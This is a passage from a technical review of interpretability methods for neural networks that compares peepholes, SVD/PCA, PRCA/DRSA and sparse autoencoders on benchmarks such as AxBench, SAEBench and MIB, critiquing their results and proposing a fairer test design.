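| Correct or incorrect prediction | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clean or mildly corrupted | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Clean or severely corrupted | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 or photographs of places | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
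| CIFAR-100 or house numbers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Clean or attacked with BIM | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Clean or attacked with PGD | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Clean or attacked with CW | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Clean or attacked with DeepFool | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The "best other" column shows the highest result among the remaining detectors. One of them, the Mahalanobis detector, measures how far an image's activations are from those typical of each class. Another, feature squeezing, compares the network's outputs for the original image and a filtered copy.

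The consistency score does worst at detecting whether a prediction is correct, which is what most users would want to know. On VGG16, it had the lowest AUC of the five methods compared. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, it also accepted 64% of incorrect ones, while softmax accepted 65%. A user who only wants to know when to trust a prediction has little reason to prefer the consistency score to the network's own softmax confidence. The two might work better together, and Manovi suggests combining them in future work.

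Its most consistent advantage is on corrupted images, where it beat every other method at all five levels of severity. This lead shrinks as the corruption gets worse, although the thesis says it grows. On VGG16, its lead over softmax fell from 0.11 at the mildest level to 0.05 at the most severe. Detecting corruption is also different from predicting a mistake. In one example, a corrupted image's score fell from 0.91 to 0.57, but the network still classified it correctly.

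On unfamiliar datasets, the consistency score was slightly better than softmax but far worse than the Mahalanobis detector for photographs of places. The consistency score needs labels for its class fractions and prototypes, although Manovi calls it unsupervised and points out that this version of the Mahalanobis detector uses labelled data.

The consistency score improved most over softmax on the BIM and PGD attacks, which make the network confidently wrong. Softmax did worse than chance on VGG16 because the attacked images often got higher confidence than the clean ones. The consistency score was close to perfect on VGG16 but did worse than other detectors on ViT-B16. For DeepFool on VGG16, it did worse than softmax. All four attacks aimed only to change the network's prediction. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to make the map look normal, and the table doesn't show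 how well the score would detect that.

Computing the score took about 2.6 milliseconds per image on VGG16 and 1.5 on ViT-B16, using a high-end graphics processor. The Mahalanobis detector took 23 and 75 milliseconds, respectively, and feature squeezing took more than 250 on both networks. Softmax confidence takes almost no extra time.

None of these results measures whether the maps are faithful explanations. If someone swapped the "bee" and "bus" rows in every map and prototype, the maps would be wrong about both classes, but every consistency score and every number in the table would stay the same. The comparison also leaves out LRP, Grad-CAM, Network Dissection and autoencoders, so it can't support the claim that peepholes explain a network better than those methods do.

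### What the method fits to data

The SVD needs no training images, but the Gaussian mixture and the class fractions do. Although neither of these two is a neural network, they are not small.

For VGG16's last convolutional layer, Manovi's tuning selected 1,481 clusters for corevectors of 377 numbers each. If every cluster has a full covariance matrix, as the thesis's description implies, the mixture contains about 106 million numbers. People can understand the formula for a Gaussian mixture, but nobody could check a mixture this large by reading its numbers.

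The 40,000 training images averaged about 27 per cluster, too few to estimate how 377 measurements vary together without strong assumptions. For the final layer of ViT-B16, the tuning selected 4,519 clusters, averaging about nine images each. One image in a cluster of nine changes a class fraction by 11 percentage points, so a faint trail in a conceptogram could come from one or two training images.

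Clustering can also give different results from different random starting points, much as autoencoders do with different seeds. The results above have no error margins across repeated fits, so we can't tell how much refitting the clusters would change a map.

### A compact classifier

Barrancos applied the method to MobileNetV2 to test whether a deliberately small network still has enough internal structure to interpret. The thesis presents conceptograms for correct, incorrect and low-confidence predictions, including images of trees and flowers from CIFAR-100. It concludes that conceptograms show class information developing through the layers and can help users judge whether to trust a prediction. This conclusion relies heavily on a person's reading of individual conceptograms.

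MobileNetV2 is a difficult case for choosing directions by singular value. After each convolution, the network rescales every channel using stored values. Doubling a filter's weights and adjusting the stored values to match doesn't change the network's output, but it increases the singular values associated with that filter. The method could therefore keep different directions for two networks that behave identically.

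Some of its layers are also depthwise, so each filter reads only one channel. Each singular vector of such a layer lies within a single channel, unless singular values are tied. If the method keeps only the strongest vectors, it could omit channels with small weights, even if the rescaling makes them important to the next layer.

Barrancos's study extends the method to a new network, but it isn't an independent replication, because its co-supervisor, Alex Marchioni, co-wrote the 2024 paper and Barrancos did the work at the University of Bologna's research centre. The university's record of the paper by Manovi and colleagues lists one Scopus citation, which suggests that few other groups have taken up the method.

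### Faults in a satellite's reaction wheels

Capelli and colleagues used peepholes in monitoring a satellite's four reaction wheels, which control the direction it faces. Each wheel sends back four streams of measurements. An autoencoder learned to reconstruct normal measurements, and it raises an alarm when it reconstructs new ones badly. The autoencoder is the network being explained, and the peephole is supposed to identify the kind of fault and the wheel it affects.

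The researchers created five types of fault by altering normal data: random noise, a constant offset, a spike, a step and a rotation of the signal. They computed peepholes, using 50 directions and 50 clusters, from the layer that produces the autoencoder's compressed code. The rows of each peephole corresponded to the five fault types or, in a separate test, to the four wheels.

The autoencoder detected the artificial faults almost perfectly, but its detection accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the peepholes. When a fault affected all the measurements, the peepholes separated most fault types, though they partly confused rotations with noise and steps. When a fault affected only one wheel, they separated the types less well and also tended to confuse offsets with steps.

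Finding the affected wheel was harder. The peepholes located spikes and noise on all four wheels, but for the other faults they strongly favoured the first wheel. Capelli and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the autoencoder and present its discovery as a benefit of the method. But the peephole itself could be the cause. It keeps 50 of the layer's directions, of which there are up to 256, so it might discard the information about the other wheels, or the clustering might lose it. Training a simple classifier on the layer's full output would help distinguish these explanations. If it could identify all four wheels, the peephole would have lost information that the autoencoder kept.

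The study also includes one real fault that experts had identified. The peepholes indicated an offset or a step, and the measurements showed such a shift. This is encouraging, but the real fault resembled types already on the list. A fault unlike any of the five would still get a peephole made up of those five labels.

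## What happens when the methods are tried on the same task?

Manovi tested how well peepholes work as an alarm, and Druc and colleagues compared singular vectors with LRP and Grad-CAM only by eye. Neither study shows which kind of explanation is better. A few other studies measure methods from two or more families on the same task, but their rankings depend heavily on how the test scores the methods and how many labelled examples each method gets.

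### Three summaries of the same activations

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared PCA, K-means clustering and NMF, three of the closely related methods from the section on autoencoders. Fel and colleagues applied them to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, one class at a time, for ten ImageNet classes. These are the averages for ResNet-50:

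| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of strengths that are zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2 gave the same order on all three measures. The results in the first two rows are almost guaranteed, because PCA minimises reconstruction error and K-means uses only one direction per image.

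The third row is more surprising because SVD, which gives the same answer for the same matrix, is supposed to be the repeatable method. When Fel and colleagues used a different set of 1,000 images each time, PCA's directions changed far more than the others did.

The measure probably exaggerates the difference, though. It uses cosine similarity, and the cluster centres for one class all contain that class's average activation. For example, two centres at (5, 1) and (5, 2) would have a similarity of 0.98 even if they represented different things. PCA's directions are perpendicular, so a mismatched pair can score zero.

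Another weakness of PCA is that it subtracts the average first, so it ignores anything equally present in every image. If every dog picture shows a dog's head, the head may not appear among the directions for "dog". Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise between the other two. They include sparse autoencoders in their formula and show some of the resulting features, but give no scores for this method.

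A direction that reconstructs the activations well may not affect the prediction, so the paper measures importance separately by applying attribution methods to concepts instead of pixels. The class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the second-to-last layer, and the paper proves that gradient times input gives the best possible order for deleting or inserting concepts in that layer. Integrated Gradients and two masking-based methods are equally good there.

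A local method's importance scores for single images can then describe a whole class, which adds information that the factorisation lacks. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

### Why variance is a poor guide to relevance

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) uses attribution at an earlier stage, to choose the directions themselves. If two images produce the activations (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and the class score is the second activation, then the first unit varies a lot but has no effect on the score.

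An SVD of these activations finds the direction u with the largest average value of (u · a)², where a is the activation vector. That average is 16 for the first unit and 1 for the second, so SVD ranks the useless unit first. Subtracting the mean makes this worse because the second unit never varies, so its average falls to zero.

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) instead maximises the average of

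(u · a)(u · c)

where c is each unit's relevance divided by its activation. LRP gives the second unit all the relevance, so c is (0, 1) for both images. The average is now 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Finding the best direction takes one standard calculation, the leading eigenvector of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. PRCA is therefore about as easy to inspect as SVD, but it inherits any errors in the attribution method that supplies c.

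Chormai and colleagues are only partly right that their approach ignores aspects of the data to which the model is invariant. If both images had the activations (4, 1), PRCA would choose the direction (0.62, 0.79), which mixes in the useless unit. This direction would get a relevance of 2.56, although the score is only 1, and the perpendicular direction would get −1.56.

To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues found one direction for each class in a middle or late layer. They drew heatmaps of only the relevance that passed through that direction, then ran a deletion test that removed image patches and filled each gap from its surroundings. The table gives the area under the score curve, where lower is better, with LRP used to compute the relevance. They tested VGG16 and NFNet-F0, a newer image classifier, on 50 ImageNet classes, and ResNet-18 on seven kinds of scene.

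| Relevance shown | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Through a random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Through the most relevant unit | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| Through the first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Through the first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

On NFNet-F0, the direction with the most variance did worse than a random one. PRCA clearly beat PCA on the first two networks, but on ResNet-18 the difference was well within the margin of error. On VGG16, PRCA also beat the full heatmap. Chormai and colleagues suggest this is because PRCA's direction leaves out signals against the class, which can hide weaker evidence for it.

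A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the layer into several groups of directions. It searches for groups that are each highly relevant for some images, and favours solutions in which no group has very little relevance. For a picture of a basketball game, four groups highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Unlike PRCA, DRSA starts from random directions and improves them step by step, so different runs could give different groups.

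This test also included Network Dissection, with units grouped by their labels. Each method produced four heatmaps per image, and the top patches from all four were deleted at once. On VGG16 with LRP, DRSA scored 2.81, Network Dissection 3.36 and random groups 4.07, where lower is better. With approximate SHAP values instead of LRP, the random groups scored 2.96, better than Network Dissection's 3.30.

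This is weak evidence against Network Dissection, because the test doesn't use the words that method produces. The test also favors splitting a heatmap into parts that cover different places. Even random groups scored much better than the single LRP heatmap, which scored 5.97.

Chormai and colleagues also compared DRSA with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, on a known fault in VGG16: the network partly recognises cartons by watermarks in Chinese characters. The relevance of one DRSA group separated images that showed this fault from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for SpRAy's best cluster. Subtracting the group's excess relevance from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on a test set with added watermarks. Retraining the last layer raised it by 4.8 points but required examples with artificial watermarks. These results are more useful than a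 deletion score, though they come from one fault in one class.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on two versions of Gemma-2, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense. In the steering task, the researchers added a direction to the model's activations while it answered questions unrelated to the concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

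| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
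| Gradient times input | 0.246 | not tested |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. It used 144 labelled texts per concept, far less data than an autoencoder needs for training, and beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are not competitive.

The detection scores reflect the quality of the labels more than the quality of the directions. When the researchers used the same labelled texts to choose a feature, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 without any retraining. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The word-count method, which doesn't use Gemma's activations, did almost as well as the improved autoencoder, so a high detection score doesn't show that a method has found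 something the model uses.

The gradient methods' scores are also easy to misread. Gradient times input scored 0.246, below the 0.5 that guessing would give, which means it tended to put the texts in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give 0.754, better than PCA or the autoencoder with its existing labels, so the attributions did carry information about the concepts. To use the gradient methods at all, the researchers had to train a classifier for each concept and then combine the scores for individual tokens into one for the text. In one place the paper describes this combining step as taking the maximum, and in another as taking the average.

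PCA was also at a disadvantage because it used only the strongest direction in texts that contained the concept, after subtracting their average. By Fel and colleagues' argument, subtracting the average could remove what the texts have in common. But Wu and colleagues found no significant difference when they included texts without the concept, so that loss isn't the main reason for PCA's low score.

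The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. The noise-cancelling microphone example in the section on LRP suggests why. Detecting the voice requires subtracting the second microphone's signal from the first, which is the direction (1, −1), but adding more voice requires increasing only the first signal, which is (1, 0). A probe learns the first kind of direction, while the difference in means is closer to the second. Neither method is wrong about the data, so which one is better depends on whether the task is detection or steering.

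Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders. With a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling features, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 for steering in AxBench. If this result holds up, the autoencoder already contained the useful directions, but the original selection missed them. However, the supervised procedure gives up one of the autoencoder's main advantages, that it doesn't need labelled examples.

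### The same number of directions

SVD and autoencoders are easier to compare on reconstruction, as long as both can use the same number of directions per input. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 200 autoencoders in eight ways and included PCA as a baseline. But this PCA keeps every component, so it reconstructs the activations perfectly and uses about as many directions per input as the layer has dimensions, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders used roughly 20 to 1,000.

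*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the closer comparison on nine language models. It sets aside the first principal component and allows each method 64 numbers per token. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 directions for every token, while adaptive PCA picks the 64 strongest for each one. The table shows the share of variance each method leaves unexplained in three of the models.

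| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 |

The autoencoder did best on all nine models. Choosing directions separately for each token, which any method could do, accounts for 23% to 57% of its advantage over fixed PCA. The rest must come from the directions it learned, which are more numerous and don't have to be perpendicular. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same calculation for two sets of vectors that summarise satellite observations. With 16 numbers per location, choosing directions separately for each location accounted for 67% of the advantage in one set and 50% in the other.

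Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial activations. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an autoencoder with unlimited features, which could store every activation as its own feature. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per input, but explain nothing. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which uses large artificial datasets with known features, a more flexible type of encoder improved reconstruction without finding the true features.

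Even among autoencoders, the ranking changes across the other SAEBench measures. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but are much better at keeping concepts separate. ReLU autoencoders do worse than the others on five of the eight measures, but those with many active features are the best at identifying a concept from a single feature.

Simpler baselines outperform autoencoders on several tasks and do worse on others. Every autoencoder beat the best single units at identifying concepts, where the baseline accuracy was 0.65. On RAVEL, the test with Paris and Tokyo, a supervised method scored 0.87, higher than any of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

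### Changing the model's internal values

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) evaluates methods by what happens when someone changes a language model's internal values. The benchmark has a separate contest for each of the two kinds of explanation it covers.

In the first, a method picks out a circuit, meaning the components and connections that matter most for a task. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with the values it would have had for a different prompt. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the other prompt's answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

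f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the chosen one, f is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can score above 1. The benchmark therefore reports the average of f over many circuit sizes separately from its average distance from 1. The first figure rewards finding what helps the model, and the second rewards matching what it does, mistakes included.

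Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did well in the first contest. The second contest tested how well methods find features that represent a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. Distributed alignment search, which learns suitable directions from examples of the variable, did best. Autoencoder features did no better than ordinary units.

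These results are evidence against using an autoencoder when someone already knows which variable to look for and has examples of it. They don't show that attribution is better than autoencoders, because the two methods weren't used to find the same thing.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition based on MIB, entries that used nonlinear functions improved substantially on earlier results in the second contest. But a flexible enough function could compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model. Barrancos's complaint about explaining one network with another applies more strongly to these methods than to an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

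### Why the results don't add up to one ranking

None of these studies covers all four families. Grad-CAM is missing from every measured comparison above, and so are singular vectors of weights.

| Study | Attribution | Network Dissection | Autoencoders | SVD or PCA of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | applied to concepts | no | shown without scores | yes |
| Chormai and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes |
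| Wu and colleagues | detection only | no | yes | yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |

The first two studies use image classifiers and the last two use language models, so we can't chain their results. Even on the same network, we use heatmaps, unit labels and directions to answer different questions.

Some tasks work for all the methods once their outputs are converted. LRP, for instance, can turn a direction into a heatmap by passing relevance only through that direction, but a poor result could then come from LRP rather than the direction. Converting Network Dissection's labels into groups of units discarded the words, and converting gradients into concept detectors required an extra classifier. Other tasks exclude some methods, because a heatmap can't name a concept and a list of unit labels can't show where the evidence is in a photograph.

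### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test could use software-drawn images like those in FunnyBirds, in which researchers can change a beak's colour without moving it. They would train some networks to rely on the colour and others on the shape, then confirm this by changing each property and measuring the effect on the scores. The people applying the explanation methods wouldn't know which property each network relied on.

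Every method would get the same images and the same number of labelled examples, counting any used to choose features or fix the sign of a direction. SVD and the autoencoder would use the same layer and the same number of active directions per image. SVD of weights and SVD of activations would be tested separately. The test would also need random directions, a supervised method such as the difference in means, and a baseline that doesn't use the network's internals. AxBench used word counts as such a baseline, which showed how little its detection task required.

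Each method would then have to predict the results of experiments on new images before anyone ran them. A heatmap might predict that covering the beak will lower the score more than covering the tail. A unit labelled "red" might predict that recolouring the beak will lower that unit's activation, and the unit's measured effect on the score would give a second prediction. For an autoencoder feature or a singular vector, the experiment would replace its value with one from a bird that has a different beak. Researchers would have to fix the rules for turning explanations into predictions in advance, because a skilled user could otherwise make a poor explanation fit the results.

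Scoring how accurately each method predicts the size of a change would measure its faithfulness. A method that can't make a prediction should get a blank instead of a zero, and the share of questions for which it makes a prediction would measure its scope. A heatmap would get a blank on the question about colour, but it could locate the evidence more accurately than any other method. Repeating the fits with new seeds and new samples of images would show which differences between methods are larger than the variation between runs.

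Transparency needs a separate test, since a method can be accurate without anyone being able to check it. Researchers could deliberately break some of the explanations, for example by swapping two labels, reversing a direction or using the wrong LRP rule in one layer. They would then record how often people who know the method find the fault, and how long it takes them. People checking SVD explanations should do well when the fault is in the factorisation, but a swapped pair of class labels in a peephole would be harder to find.
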